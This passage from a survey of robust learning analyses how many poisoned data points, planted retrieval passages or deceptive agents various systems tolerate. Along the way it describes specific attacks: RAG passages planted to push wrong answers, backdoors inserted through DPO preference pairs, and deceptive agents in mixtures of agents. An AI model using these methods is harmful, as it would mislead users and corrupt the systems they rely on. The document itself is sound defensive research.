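A simplified version of their proof shows why the tolerance falls. Suppose six hospitals train a model, and one of its parameters matters only for a rare disease. Four honest hospitals have no patients with the disease, so their gradients for that parameter are zero. The fifth is also honest and has some, and its gradient, a, pulls the parameter towards the right value. The sixth is hostile and invents patients whose gradient pulls the parameter just as hard towards a different value. Nothing the server receives shows which of the two is lying, and the two values can be any distance apart. The honest gradients are a, 0, 0, 0 and 0, with an average of a/5 and a spread of 4a²/25. The spread is four times the square of the average, so B is 2, and one hostile hospital in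 six is enough to make the error arbitrarily large.

With only one uninformed hospital, B is 1 and one hostile hospital in three is enough. With none, B is 0 and the attacker needs one in two, which is the classical limit of one half. In each case the attacker only has to match the number of honest hospitals that know about the parameter, because the uninformed ones can't contradict him.

Allouah and colleagues prove that even below the breakdown point, the error is at least proportional to G² × f/(n − (2 + B²)f). With B = 2, raising the hostile share f/n from 5 to 15 per cent multiplies this lower bound by 21.

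Another experiment tested four robust rules on handwritten digits, with ten honest workers who each held images of a single digit. The hostile workers sent reversed gradients. All four rules failed when more than a quarter of the workers were hostile, well below one half. A cleverer attack might need fewer hostile workers.

### Two ways round the limit

Toso, Anderson and colleagues (2026) point out in *On the Gradient Heterogeneity Dynamics of Adversarially Robust Federated Regression* that B is usually assumed in advance. For linear regression, they derive it and find that B² shrinks in proportion to 1/τ, where τ is the number of fresh examples each worker uses per round. With large enough batches, training therefore converges for any hostile share below one half, but an error proportional to κ remains because the honest workers have different best models.

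This doesn't contradict the 1/(2 + B²) result, which covers the worst problem with a given B. Toso and colleagues assume that every honest worker's inputs vary equally in every direction, so each worker has evidence about every parameter. This assumption rules out the uninformed hospitals. More data would not have helped those hospitals, since they had no patients with the disease.

The server could also score each worker against trusted data of its own. Ruan, Wang and Liu (2026), in *Byzantine-Robust Distributed SGD*, note that such methods fall outside this theory, but that clean data are often unavailable. They prove that without such data, the error caused by disagreement among honest workers is unavoidable, but workers can remove the error caused by sampling noise by averaging their own gradients over time.

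### An argument that large models cannot be secured

*On the Impossible Safety of Large AI Models* (El-Mhamdi, Farhadkhani and colleagues, 2022) extends the same idea to large models, which learn from text by huge numbers of users who disagree with one another, some of them hostile. It argues that secure training is unlikely to be easier than estimating a mean securely, because training works by averaging gradients. Secure mean estimation has a minimum error that rises with the users' disagreement and, the paper argues, with the number of parameters. The paper concludes that a large model can't be both highly accurate and secure.

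The theorem behind this concerns N users, f of them hostile, who each submit a vector of length at most Δ. No estimator can guarantee a squared distance from the honest mean of at most

f²Δ² / (2(N − f)²)

Two scenarios are enough for the proof. Suppose nine users submit −1 and one submits +1. If the +1 is hostile, the honest mean is −1. If one of the nine is hostile instead, the honest mean is −7/9. The estimator receives the same ten numbers either way, so its estimate must be wrong by at least 1/9 in one of the scenarios.

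The theorem is sound, but each step from it to the conclusion is weaker than it looks.

Estimating a mean is a special case of learning, and no method can estimate every mean securely, so no method is secure for every learning problem. A particular problem, such as predicting text, may still be easier than the worst case. A hostile worker can send any gradient, but someone who posts text online can only produce gradients that some text would cause. El-Mhamdi and colleagues cite a proof that the two attacks are equivalent under certain conditions for linear and logistic regression, but these models are much simpler than a language model.

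The number of parameters, d, does not appear in the theorem. It enters only through the further assumption that Δ, the length of the longest vector a user may submit, grows like √d. With 10¹² parameters and one hostile user in a thousand, El-Mhamdi and colleagues get a squared error of at least 10⁶. But Δ is then also 10⁶, so an error of that size has length 1,000, which is a thousandth of Δ, the same fraction as the hostile share of users.

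The proof also places all the disagreement along a single line. If users instead differ by a moderate amount σ in each of d directions, their vectors are still about σ√d long, but the spread along any one line is only σ. *Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning with Optimal Statistical Rates and Privacy Guarantees* (2022) describes estimators for this case whose error is of order σ√ε, where ε is the hostile share, regardless of the number of parameters. As in Loh's comparison of medians, the coordinate-wise rules can do much worse, here with errors of order σ√(εd). If one user in a thousand is hostile and there are 10¹² parameters, the two figures are about 0.03σ and 32,000σ. An error that grows with dimension can therefore result from the choice of rule rather than from a limit on learning in general.

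El-Mhamdi and colleagues accept that learning can be secured when honest users have plenty of similar data. Their case against secure learning relies on honest users disagreeing, and it is strong when they do. For example, people complete "the greatest tennis player of all time is" with different names, and more data won't make them agree.

### From a wrong average to a harmful model

Distance between parameters is a poor measure of harm. Changing a large network's parameters hardly affects its output in many directions, so a large error may do nothing. A small error in a chosen direction may be enough for a backdoor. El-Mhamdi and colleagues give examples of harm that manipulated models could do, such as recommending propaganda, but their theorem doesn't connect the error floor to any of these harms.

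Hoang (2024), in *The poison of dimensionality*, comes closer, with a result about the trained model itself. The models are linear and logistic regressions, and the defence replaces the average gradient with the geometric median (the point with the smallest total distance to all the gradients) or with an average of gradients clipped to a maximum length. With H honest examples and P poisoned ones, an attacker can choose any target model and make it a resting point of training once the number of parameters D satisfies

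D ≥ 169H²/P²

For linear regression, the attacker draws ordinary-looking inputs and labels them with the target model's predictions. The target model fits these P examples perfectly, so their gradients there are zero. The H honest gradients would move the model away from the target, but when the number of dimensions D is large, they point in nearly unrelated directions and mostly cancel. After each is scaled to length 1, their sum has length at most about 13H/√D. If that is no more than P, the attacker's zero gradients keep the geometric median at zero.

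With one poisoned example per hundred honest ones, the threshold is about 1.7 million parameters. This is the best support so far for the claim that size itself is a danger. The objection about relative error doesn't defeat it, because the honest average shrinks as D grows while the attacker's share does not. However, the theorem shows only that training would stay at the attacker's model if it reached it, not that training would reach it. At 1.7 million parameters, the theorem also requires about 150 billion honest examples, although a variant covers smaller datasets with more poison. Hoang's extension to neural networks is informal.

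No one seems to have published a direct reply to El-Mhamdi and colleagues. On the evidence so far, they have shown that no rule can reliably recover what honest contributors want on average when those contributors disagree and some others lie, but not that the resulting model must behave dangerously.

To limit the attacker's budget, they want developers to verify the people who supply data, ideally with one identity per human being. A limit on the share of hostile users means little if one person can create a million accounts, and they note that Facebook removed 6 billion fake accounts in 2019 alone. As with votes on a leaderboard, verification makes each contaminated item harder to add without changing how many an attack needs.

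### Corrupted human feedback

Developers rely on a much smaller group of contributors when they train a model on human preferences. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), annotators compare pairs of answers, and a reward model learns to give the preferred answers higher scores, usually with the Bradley–Terry formula. The developer then trains the language model to write answers that score highly. Direct preference optimization (DPO), a popular shortcut, trains the language model directly on the pairs.

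Most guarantees are stated in terms of corrupted pairs rather than hostile annotators, but it is easy to convert between the two. If 200 annotators label equal numbers of pairs, each controls 0.5 per cent of the pairs.

*Corruption Robust Offline Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback* (Mandal, Kamalaruban and colleagues, 2026) considers an attacker who can inspect the data and rewrite a share ε of the pairs, including the answers themselves. Its method repeatedly fits the reward to the share 1 − ε of pairs that the reward explains best, then seeks behaviour that scores well even under the most pessimistic reward consistent with the data. The bound on how far the result can fall short of the best behaviour depends on what the comparisons cover. It grows almost in proportion to ε if they cover everything well, and like √ε or ε^(1/4) under two weaker conditions. To halve the bound, a developer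 would have to cut the corruption by a factor of about 2, 4 or 16, respectively.

These bounds show how the damage scales, but they are too loose to certify a real system. They assume that the reward is a weighted sum of d known features, and the √ε bound grows like d^(3/2). Even with all the unstated constants set to 1, the √ε bound for single answers with 1,000 features exceeds the largest possible reward unless fewer than about one pair in a million is corrupt.

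*Robust Reinforcement Learning from Corrupted Human Feedback* (Bukharin, Hong and colleagues, 2024) introduces R³M, a method that doesn't assume a fixed share of corrupt pairs. For each pair, R³M adds a separate correction δ to the score gap in the Bradley–Terry formula, and this correction can account for a bad label. A penalty of λ|δ| keeps most corrections at zero and caps the pull of any pair at λ. If a label contradicts the current rewards by 3, the pair would normally pull with strength 0.95, but with λ = 0.1 the strength is only 0.1.

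Bukharin and colleagues prove that the squared error in the rewards is at most a constant times (s + m)/n, where s is the number of corrupt pairs, m is proportional to the number of rewards to be learned, and n is the number of pairs. This bound approaches zero as n grows only if s grows more slowly than n. If s is √n, for example, corrupt pairs make up 1 per cent of 10,000 pairs but 0.1 per cent of a million. If the share stays at 1 per cent, the bound does not approach zero.

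The theorem doesn't show that the corrections help, because it sets the penalty so high that the cap equals 1. No pair's pull reaches 1, so every correction is zero and the method is the same as ordinary fitting. The experiments are better evidence. R³M beat standard training on three simulated robots under three kinds of labelling error, and on dialogue and summarisation with a 7-billion-parameter model. However, no attacker chose the errors in these experiments.

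A fixed number of planted pairs, such as 250, easily satisfies the condition on s, but the guarantee is for the squared error averaged over the training pairs, which a backdoor would barely change. If 250 pairs in a million have errors of 10 each, they add only 0.025 to that average.

Both guarantees also assume that a single true reward underlies all the honest labels. In federated learning terms, this is close to assuming that honest contributors agree. When they don't, a method that discards the pairs that fit its model worst may discard the labels of an honest minority, and an attacker who imitates that minority can hide in the same way as the sixth hospital.

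### Attacks on preference data

Measured attacks have needed only small shares of the data. *SAFER* (2025) cites two results from 2024. Pathmanathan and colleagues planted a backdoor through DPO by poisoning 0.5 per cent of the pairs, the output of one annotator in 200. Wu and colleagues manipulated models by flipping 0.3 per cent of the labels. *Can Small-Scale Data Poisoning Exacerbate Dialect-Linked Biases in Large Language Models?* (2025) describes RankPoison, in which a hostile annotator flips labels to make a model write longer answers while leaving its other behaviour largely intact. These percentages don't establish whether an attack's success depends on the share of poisoned pairs or on their number, and the results on pretraining are a reason not to assume either.

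*Efficient Preference Poisoning Attack on Offline RLHF* (2026) cites a contrasting theoretical result from Nika and colleagues (2025), who showed that an attacker who adds preference pairs may need a large number of them to mislead RLHF. Much of the difference is probably because planting a backdoor is a much narrower goal than misleading the model in general.

*Robust Direct Preference Optimization under Preference Label-Flip Attacks* (2026) assumes an attacker can flip at most K labels. If the model gives the labelled preference a probability p, the pair pulls the model towards the preferred answer with strength 1 − p. After a flip, it pulls the other way with strength p, so the total change is 1 whatever p is. Both the attacker and the defender can therefore predict a flip's effect. The proposed defence removes the K pairs whose flips would matter most, or gives them less weight, and trains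 on the rest. Its bounds on the gradient error hold for every set of up to K flips, and they separate the error caused by surviving flips from the error caused by losing honest data.

Counting flipped labels misses attacks that alter the inputs. *DPOison-VL* (2026) poisons models that answer questions about images by changing only the images, within an ℓ∞ limit, and leaves every preference label correct. Describing this attack takes two budgets, one for how many pairs the attacker alters and one for how much each image may change. In Hoang's analysis, an attacker who can also design the inputs does about √D times as much harm in high dimensions as one who can only flip labels, which suggests that being able to alter the images is valuable to an attacker.

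Developers can avoid preference labels for tasks with checkable answers, such as mathematics. The model writes several answers, a fixed rule scores them, and training favours the higher-scoring ones. *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training* (2026) notes that this leaves an attacker no preference labels to corrupt, provided the developer trusts the computers involved. Blagoev and colleagues have shown that untrusted machines can poison the training when they generate the answers, in which case the contaminated item is again a worker.

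## Question answering from retrieved passages

Many systems look up documents before they answer, so an attacker can change their answers by planting text among those documents, without touching the model's training data. In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), a program called a retriever turns the question and every stored passage into lists of numbers, then picks the k passages whose numbers are most similar to the question's. A language model reads the question and those k passages and writes an answer. AI search engines do this with web pages.

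With retrieval, the contamination fraction can be calculated over all the passages in the store or only those the model reads. For the same attack, the fraction among passages read can be half a million times larger than the fraction in the store.

### Five texts among 2.7 million

In *PoisonedRAG*, Zou, Geng and colleagues (2024) took 100 factual questions from each of three datasets, chose a wrong answer to each, and planted five passages per question. Their attacker could not read the store or query the retriever or the model. Each planted passage began with the exact question so that the retriever would rank it highly. GPT-4 wrote the rest, about 30 words supporting the wrong answer, such as a report that Tim Cook had become head of OpenAI.

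For the Natural Questions dataset, the store held 2,681,468 clean passages, so five planted ones made up about 0.0002 per cent of it. But the retriever returned only five passages, and on average 96 per cent of those were the attacker's. PaLM 2, a Google language model, gave the attacker's answer 97 per cent of the time, compared with 99 per cent on HotpotQA and 91 per cent on MS-MARCO.

With a larger store of 21 million Wikipedia passages, the attack still succeeded on 94 to 100 per cent of the same questions. A planted passage only has to outrank the genuine passages closest to the question, so millions of passages on other subjects don't hinder it. *SilentRetrieval* (2026) cites a benchmark of 13 attacks in which expanding the store did make attacks less effective, which could happen if the added passages concern the target question. The attack is also narrow, since planted passages were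 retrieved for 0.3 per cent of 1,000 other questions and changed none of the answers.

Zou and colleagues also varied how many of the five retrieved passages were planted. The table shows how often the model gave the attacker's answer.

| Planted passages among five | Natural Questions | HotpotQA | MS-MARCO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 48% | 54% | 44% |
| 2 | 76% | 64% | 65% |
| 3 | 84% | 78% | 84% |
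| 4 | 90% | 88% | 93% |
| 5 | 100% | 100% | 99% |

Planting one of the five passages was enough for the attack to succeed about half the time. If the answer had been chosen by majority vote, with every unplanted passage supporting the correct answer, the attacker would have needed to plant three. A model that processes all the passages together therefore seems closer to a mean than to a median. But some of the unplanted passages probably didn't contain the correct answer. According to *Practical Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025), the attack works only when planted passages outnumber those with the correct answer, and there may be far fewer than five of those.

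Retrieving more passages to dilute the planted ones helped only partly. When the retriever returned 50 passages, the attacker's five made up about 10 per cent of what the model read, and the attack still succeeded on 41 per cent of HotpotQA questions. Rewording the question before the search lowered the attack's success rate on Natural Questions from 97 to 87 per cent. A perplexity filter could not separate planted passages from genuine ones, probably because GPT-4 wrote the planted ones in ordinary prose.

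### Reading each passage separately

*Certifiably Robust RAG against Retrieval Corruption* (Xiang, Wu and colleagues, 2024) presents RobustRAG, a defence that stops a planted passage from affecting how the model reads the others. RobustRAG divides the k retrieved passages into groups, by default one passage each, has the model answer from each group alone, and combines the answers. The attacker knows everything about the system and can insert k′ passages, with any content and at any rank, among the k. Each planted passage pushes the lowest-ranked honest passage off the list, so k − k′ honest passages remain.

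For multiple-choice questions, the system can count each passage's answer as a vote. A margin rule like the one for shards then applies, and the winning answer is safe if it leads by more than k′ votes among the honest passages. Free-text answers are harder to count because the same answer can be worded differently, as with "Mount Everest" and "Everest is the highest."

Keyword aggregation solves this by counting how many answers contain each keyword. The model answers the question from each passage separately, or replies "I don't know". A program extracts the keywords from each answer and counts each keyword once per answer, so an attacker gains nothing by repeating a word within one answer. The program keeps the keywords whose count reaches a threshold, which for short answers is 3 or a fifth of the number of answers, whichever is smaller. The model then answers the question again using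 only those keywords.

Suppose nine honest passages and one planted passage all yield answers about the highest mountain, so the threshold is 2. All nine honest answers contain "Everest", one also contains "Nepal", and another contains "Himalayas". The planted answer, "Fuji", has a count of 1 and is dropped. The attacker can only repeat "Nepal" or "Himalayas" to raise their counts to 2, so there are four possible keyword lists: "Everest" alone, with either of the other words, or with both. Xiang and colleagues run the model on every possible list and certify the question if the answer is right each time. If the attacker controls more than 15 keywords, there are too many lists to check, so they count the question as uncertified.

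The printed procedure seems to miss a case. If only four honest passages yield answers and the planted one brings the total to five, the threshold falls to 1 and "Fuji" passes, but none of the lists the procedure checks would include it. Unless the code handles this case separately, some of the keyword certificates may be wrong.

Decoding aggregation instead combines the answers one token at a time. For each passage, the model gives every possible next token a probability. The system adds these up across passages and writes the token with the highest total. A planted passage can add at most 1 to any token's total, so k′ of them can cut the leading token's lead by at most k′. If "Everest" has a total of 7.2 from nine honest passages and the runner-up has 0.9, one planted passage can cut the lead from 6.3 to no lower than 5.3. A short answer gets a certificate if the lead exceeds k′ at every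 token.

For longer texts such as biographies, Xiang and colleagues also set a minimum lead. When the top token's lead is below this minimum, the system instead writes the token that the model would choose without any passages, which the attacker can't influence. Sometimes the attacker can determine which of these two tokens the system writes. The certification procedure then follows both possibilities, producing a branching tree of texts, and uses the worst text's score.

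### What the certificates cover

Xiang and colleagues tested RobustRAG with ten passages from Google Search and one planted passage. They used 100 questions each from Natural Questions and RealtimeQA, a dataset of questions about recent news. The table gives the results for keyword aggregation.

| Dataset | Model | Accuracy without passages | Accuracy with RobustRAG, no attack | Certified accuracy |
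|---|---|---|---|---|
| RealtimeQA | Mistral-7B | 8% | 71% | 38% |
| RealtimeQA | Llama-2-7B | 2% | 64% | 34% |
| RealtimeQA | GPT-3.5 | 2% | 56% | 38% |
| Natural Questions | Mistral-7B | 30% | 61% | 26% |
| Natural Questions | Llama-2-7B | 10% | 56% | 31% |
| Natural Questions | GPT-3.5 | 25% | 54% | 37% |

A certified accuracy of 38 per cent means that the system answers 38 of the 100 questions correctly whatever the planted passage contains. Decoding aggregation, which doesn't have the keyword procedure's possible flaw, had a certified accuracy of between 29 and 37 per cent. On multiple-choice questions, certified accuracy was about 70 per cent.

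Ordinary RAG has no certified accuracy. Without an attack, it got 69 per cent of RealtimeQA questions right with Mistral, 61 with Llama and 65 with GPT-3.5. Keyword aggregation therefore lowered accuracy only with GPT-3.5. Actual attacks did much less damage than the certified worst case. With one planted passage, RobustRAG gave the attacker's answer at most 15 per cent of the time, whereas a planted instruction succeeded against ordinary RAG in up to 97 per cent of the short-answer tests.

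The right baseline for a certificate is the accuracy of a model that reads no passages, since nobody can attack that model through them. Mistral answers 30 per cent of Natural Questions from memory, slightly more than the 26 or 29 per cent that RobustRAG certifies. Its biographies score 59 out of 100 from memory, and the best certified score is 51. When there is no attack, RobustRAG is still more accurate than a model answering from memory. Its certificates are most useful for recent news, which the models can answer few questions about from memory.

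The guarantee weakens as the attacker plants more passages. With three planted passages out of ten, certified accuracy on multiple-choice questions was still above 50 per cent, but with five it was zero. The guarantee also weakens if the attacker can overwrite any retrieved passage, instead of only pushing out the lowest-ranked one, because the attacker can then remove the most useful evidence. Allowing such overwriting lowered Mistral's certified accuracy with keywords from 38 to 28 per cent on RealtimeQA and from 26 to 20 per cent on Natural Questions.

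Calculating a certificate requires the clean passages and the correct answer. Certified accuracy therefore measures how well a system does on a benchmark, and someone who asks a new question can't tell whether the guarantee covers it.

### Choosing passages by their position

*PRA-RAG* (Tan, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) selects passages before the model answers, which is faster than generating an answer from each one. The method retrieves eight passages and forms all 56 possible groups of three. Each passage has an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its content, and the three embeddings in a group are joined into one vector. The method looks for the group whose vector is at the centre of the smallest ball containing more than half of the 56 vectors. The model receives a weighted average of that group's three embeddings.

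The proof requires most groups to be clean, but grouping increases the contaminated share. One planted passage is 12.5 per cent of the eight but appears in 21 of the 56 groups, or 37.5 per cent. With two planted passages, 36 groups, or 64 per cent, contain at least one, so the guarantee fails. Tan and colleagues describe their main tests as 20 per cent poisoning, but they round down to one passage in eight.

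They compared PRA-RAG with five other defences, including RobustRAG, against Zou and colleagues' attack. With Mistral-7B, the accuracy under attack and the attack success rate were:

| Defence | Natural Questions | MS-MARCO | HotpotQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 26% / 46% | 33% / 18% | 17% / 48% |
| RobustRAG (keywords) | 66% / 9% | 66% / 12% | 56% / 24% |
| PRA-RAG | 62% / 1% | 63% / 1% | 37% / 3% |

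PRA-RAG almost never gave the attacker's answer, but RobustRAG was more accurate on all three datasets. On HotpotQA, the attack lowered PRA-RAG's accuracy from 49 to 37 per cent but produced the attacker's answer only 3 per cent of the time, so most of the damage was wrong answers or refusals that the attacker hadn't chosen. That would be enough for an attacker who only wanted to make the system useless. With another model, Vicuna-7B, PRA-RAG was more accurate than RobustRAG on every dataset. It was also faster, taking about 6 seconds per question with its default settings, compared with 26 or 27 for RobustRAG.

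PRA-RAG's certificate limits the angle by which a planted passage can turn the selected vector, but it doesn't guarantee that the answer stays the same. Under attack, the average limit was between 69 and 89 degrees for Mistral and reached 134 degrees for Vicuna. Two vectors 90 degrees apart have zero cosine similarity, so these limits would allow a complete change of content. The proof also assumes that groups containing a planted passage are clearly separated from clean groups, which a careful attacker would try to prevent.

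Quan, Gao and colleagues (2026) rely on a similar assumption in *RAGSentinel*. They have a second model read the question with each passage, measure how its internal state differs from its state for the question alone, and discard passages whose differences are far from the geometric median. They prove that this removes every planted passage if fewer than half are planted and each planted passage is far enough from every genuine one, but they don't claim that false passages are always that far away. They assume that the attacker has no access to the second model, but that model can be freely available, so a real attacker could try several likely candidates. RobustRAG's certificate is stronger in this respect because it holds for any planted text.

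### When the answer is spread over several passages

Reading passages separately fails when no single passage contains the answer. To identify who was prime minister when a novelist was born, a model may need one passage with the birth date and another with a list of prime ministers. It can only output "I don't know" from either passage alone.

Larger groups help only if the passages needed for an answer end up in the same group. If ten passages are randomly split into groups of two, a given pair shares a group one time in nine. Even then, only one group has the full answer, and one planted passage can offset it with a false answer. A certificate needs several groups that each contain all the evidence. Larger groups also leave fewer answers to combine. Groups of five produce only two answers, and a single planted passage corrupts one of them.

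Xiang and colleagues tested only questions that a single passage can answer, and they suggest breaking harder questions into simple steps. But each step would need its own certificate. If 38 per cent of simple questions had certificates, and the two steps of a harder question were independent, both steps would have certificates only about 14 per cent of the time.

HotpotQA was designed for questions that draw on several passages. In Tan and colleagues' tests without an attack, RobustRAG scored 57 per cent on it with Mistral, compared with 55 for ordinary RAG, but only 44 with Vicuna, compared with 55. The Mistral result may mean that the model could answer many of these questions from one passage or from memory. If so, these averages understate the loss on questions that do need several passages.

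### From planted texts to retrieved passages

RobustRAG's guarantee depends on k′, the number of planted passages that reach the model. An attacker is limited by how many texts they can add to the store, and the retriever determines how many of those reach the model. Zou and colleagues planted five texts per question, and nearly all of them were retrieved. If five planted texts took five of RobustRAG's ten places, none of its certificates would apply. Xiang and colleagues tested RobustRAG against this type of attack, but with only one planted passage.

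Xiang and colleagues argue that k′ stays small in web search because an attacker is unlikely to take over all the top results. This is plausible for popular questions, where a new site has to compete with many established ones, but less plausible for obscure questions. Other defences try to keep k′ small by using information about the source. *Retrieved But Not Reliable* (2026) describes a retriever that considers each source's authority, and *ReliabilityRAG* (2025) uses signals such as search rank to select documents. Attackers can manipulate rank, so Xiang and colleagues don't rely on it, but such signals still make it harder to get a planted passage retrieved.

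Counting passages can also understate what one attacker controls. For their Wikipedia test, Zou and colleagues split every article into 100-word passages, so a person who rewrote one article could supply several of the passages the model reads. On the web, one company can own many sites. A limit on the number of independent sources would describe such attackers better, but a certificate for k′ passages doesn't provide that limit.

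### Whether the honest passages know the answer

A small k′ does not guarantee a robust answer if few honest passages are useful. Xiang and colleagues point out that a robust answer is possible only when the useful honest passages outnumber the planted ones. If two of ten passages contain the answer, two planted passages are enough to match them, and the other six honest passages don't help. The relevant total is therefore the number of useful passages, which varies from question to question.

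Attackers can exploit this by choosing questions that few pages answer, such as the telephone number of a small company's help desk. Average accuracy on a benchmark is weak evidence of accuracy on such questions. Honest pages can also be wrong. In 2024, Google's AI Overviews suggested putting glue on pizza because of unreliable material on the web. A defence based on agreement would repeat any mistake that most of the retrieved pages shared.

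Agents that use tools often retrieve only one passage, such as an email, a file or a program's reply. In that case k is 1, and an attacker who controls that text controls everything the agent has retrieved. Giving the same email to several agents wouldn't help, because they would all read the same corrupted text. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) argue more generally in *From AI-Generated Content to Agentic Action* that defences designed for models that only turn inputs into outputs don't carry over cleanly to models that read outside data and act on it.

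Zou and colleagues also attacked an agent that could search the store several times before answering. The attack succeeded on 72 per cent of Natural Questions, 58 per cent of HotpotQA and 52 per cent of MS-MARCO questions. It succeeded less often than against ordinary RAG, possibly because the agent wrote its own search queries, while each planted passage repeated the original question. An agent could use RobustRAG for a fact that many independent sources report, such as an exchange rate, but not for the contents of a particular email.

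## Teams of agents with faulty or hostile members

Developers often give one task to several language-model agents, hoping they will catch each other's mistakes. The contaminated item is then an agent, and the total is the number of agents on the team. Some teams vote, some discuss until they agree, and others have a main agent that assigns work and combines the results. The theory of how many bad members a team can tolerate predates language models and comes from research on unreliable computers.

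### Three generals and one traitor

Lamport, Shostak and Pease (1982), in *The Byzantine Generals Problem*, imagined generals who are camped around a city and communicate only by messenger. A commander sends an order to his lieutenants. All loyal lieutenants must obey the same order, and if the commander is loyal, it must be the one he sent. Traitors may send any message, including different messages to different people.

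Three generals can't do this if one is a traitor. Suppose the commander tells Lieutenant 1 to attack, but Lieutenant 2 reports that the commander told him to retreat. Either Lieutenant 2 is lying or the commander sent two different orders, and Lieutenant 1 sees the same messages in both cases. Since the commander may be loyal, Lieutenant 1 has to attack. By the same reasoning, Lieutenant 2 has to retreat whenever the commander tells him to. A traitorous commander can therefore make one attack and the other retreat.

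A fourth general solves the problem. Each lieutenant passes on the order he received to the other two, then follows the majority of the three versions he has. If one lieutenant lies, each loyal lieutenant still has two true versions, so he follows the true order. If the commander is the traitor, all three lieutenants are loyal and have the same three versions, so they make the same choice. In general, n generals can cope with f traitors only if n is at least 3f + 1. If 3f generals could do it, three generals could each simulate f of them and cope with one traitor, which is impossible.

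The breakdown point for agreement is therefore n/3, rounded up, divided by n. That is 1/3 for three generals, 2/4 for four and 3/7 for seven, and it approaches one third for large teams. The median tolerates more, up to one half, because everyone who computes it sees the same numbers. Digital signatures restore that advantage because a lieutenant can show the others what the commander signed. Pease, Shostak and Lamport showed in *Reaching Agreement in the Presence of Faults* (1980) that, with signatures, 2f + 1 processors are enough to tolerate f faulty ones. Many teams of agents get the same protection from software that shows every message to every member.

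A team can also agree on something bad, even when it meets the 3f + 1 bound. Lamport and colleagues argued that a few traitors can swing a vote only when the loyal generals are almost evenly divided, and that neither plan is bad in that case. This is reasonable for battle plans but not for questions with a right answer. Suppose three honest agents vote for the right answer, while two honest and two hostile agents vote for the wrong one. The wrong answer wins by four votes to three, even though seven agents meet the bound for two traitors.

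### Agents that cannot settle on a number

*Can AI Agents Agree?* (Berdoz, Rugli and Wattenhofer, 2026) tested whether language models can reach agreement at all. Each agent started with a random number between 0 and 50. In each round, the agents announced a number with a reason, read the others' announcements and voted on whether to stop. A run ended when two thirds of the agents voted to stop, or after 50 rounds. It succeeded if all honest agents held the same number and one of them had started with it.

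A breakdown point is not very informative about a team that often fails with no hostile members. Without hostile agents, only 41.6 per cent of 600 runs succeeded. The rate was 67.4 per cent for Qwen3-14B and 15.8 per cent for the smaller Qwen3-8B, so stronger models may do better still. The success rate fell from 46.6 per cent in teams of four to 33.3 per cent in teams of sixteen. Just warning Qwen3-14B that hostile agents might be present lowered its rate from 75.4 to 59.1 per cent. A short program that had each agent adopt the lowest number announced would have succeeded every time.

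Berdoz and colleagues then added one to four hostile agents to a group of eight honest ones, with 25 runs for each number of hostile agents. Even one hostile agent sharply reduced the success rate. Nearly all failures were timeouts, and the honest agents rarely stopped on an invalid result.

The design of the game explains part of this. The prompt told hostile agents to prevent agreement, so they had no particular wrong number to promote. Adding hostile agents also made it harder for the honest ones to stop the game. If the hostile agents refused to vote to stop, a team of nine with one hostile agent needed votes from six of its eight honest agents, while a team of twelve with four hostile agents needed votes from all eight. The hostile agents couldn't send different messages to different members, so the experiment didn't test the attack behind the 3f + 1 bound.

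### One deceptive agent in seven

A mixture of agents doesn't need its members to agree, because one member writes the final answer. *This Is Your Doge, If It Please You* (Wolf, Yoon and Bogunovic, 2025) tests a version in which three agents answer a question, three more read those answers and write their own, and a seventh combines the second set.

On 805 general questions, Llama-3.1-70B working alone beat a GPT-4 model's answers 38.1 per cent of the time, after an adjustment for length. As the final member of a mixture, it won 49.2 per cent. When one agent in the second layer argued for false conclusions, the figure fell to 37.9 per cent, which cancelled the whole gain. If breakdown means doing no better than the single model, the threshold breakdown point here is at most 1/7. (Wolf and colleagues don't use the term.)

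That deceptive agent was Llama-3.1-405B, a larger model than the one writing the final answer. Making a large model deceptive instead of honest lowered the score by 11.3 points, compared with 4.5 to 7.0 points for two smaller models in the same position. A limit on the number of hostile agents counts all of these attacks equally.

The damage was greater when members held different information. In a reading test, every agent except the final one was given a separate part of a story. The honest agents also had the right answer, which makes the test somewhat artificial. One deceptive agent lowered accuracy from 92.8 to 44.3 per cent, close to the 37.9 per cent that the final agent scored with no help. Removing the deceptive agent's contribution raised accuracy by 45 points, even though its part of the story was then missing, so most of the harm came from its false argument rather than the lost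 information.

### The same number in different places

Wolf and colleagues also varied the positions of three deceptive agents in the mixture when every agent could read the whole story. Accuracy was 23 per cent with all three in the first layer and 64 per cent with all three in the second, compared with 97 per cent when every agent was honest. Deceptive agents in the second layer had read true answers from the first, which seems to have weakened their arguments. When they ignored those answers, they did more harm the closer they were to the final agent.

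In a star network, one hub agent exchanges messages with all the others, which don't message each other directly. The 2026 study *Don't Trust Stubborn Neighbors* found that attackers succeeded about twice as often from the hub as from an outer position or in a team where every agent was connected to every other.

*Rethinking the Reliability of Multi-agent System* (Zheng, Chen and colleagues, 2025) compared six network shapes. The most extreme teams had one good agent and six bad ones. In one experiment, each agent could adopt a neighbour's answer if a program that read the models' internal states rated that neighbour as more confident. Only the good agent started with the right answers. The final accuracy matches a count of the agents that could receive its answers, assuming that the good agent was not at an end of the chain-shaped network.

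| Network | Agents that hear the good one, including itself | Average accuracy afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone connected | 7 of 7 | 100% |
| Star with the good agent at the hub | 7 of 7 | 100% |
| Chain | 3 of 7 | 43% |
| Star with a bad agent at the hub | 2 of 7 | 29% |

Zheng and colleagues conclude that language-model teams can exceed the classical one-third limit. But their "malicious" agents were weaker models, and none was trying to deceive the others. The tests used ten questions per task, which were chosen because weaker models tend to get them wrong. The results therefore don't bear on a limit that covers the worst possible behaviour.

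A budget can take position into account by limiting how many hostile neighbours each honest agent has. Lee, Yun and colleagues (2026) use such a limit, F, from earlier work on networks in *Robust Multi-Agent LLMs under Byzantine Faults*. Suppose 100 agents form a ring and each communicates with the five on either side. If every fifth agent is hostile, the ring has 20 hostile agents, but each honest agent has only two as neighbours. Three hostile agents side by side would give some honest agents three hostile neighbours, so a budget of F = 2 allows the 20 evenly spaced agents but not the three adjacent ones.

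The limit is useful only if the network has enough connections. Lee and colleagues require a network in which ignoring any F neighbours per agent can't split the team into groups that never hear from each other. Every agent therefore needs at least F + 1 neighbours. A star network fails even for F = 1, because its outer members have only one neighbour each.

### A forged file and a weak reader

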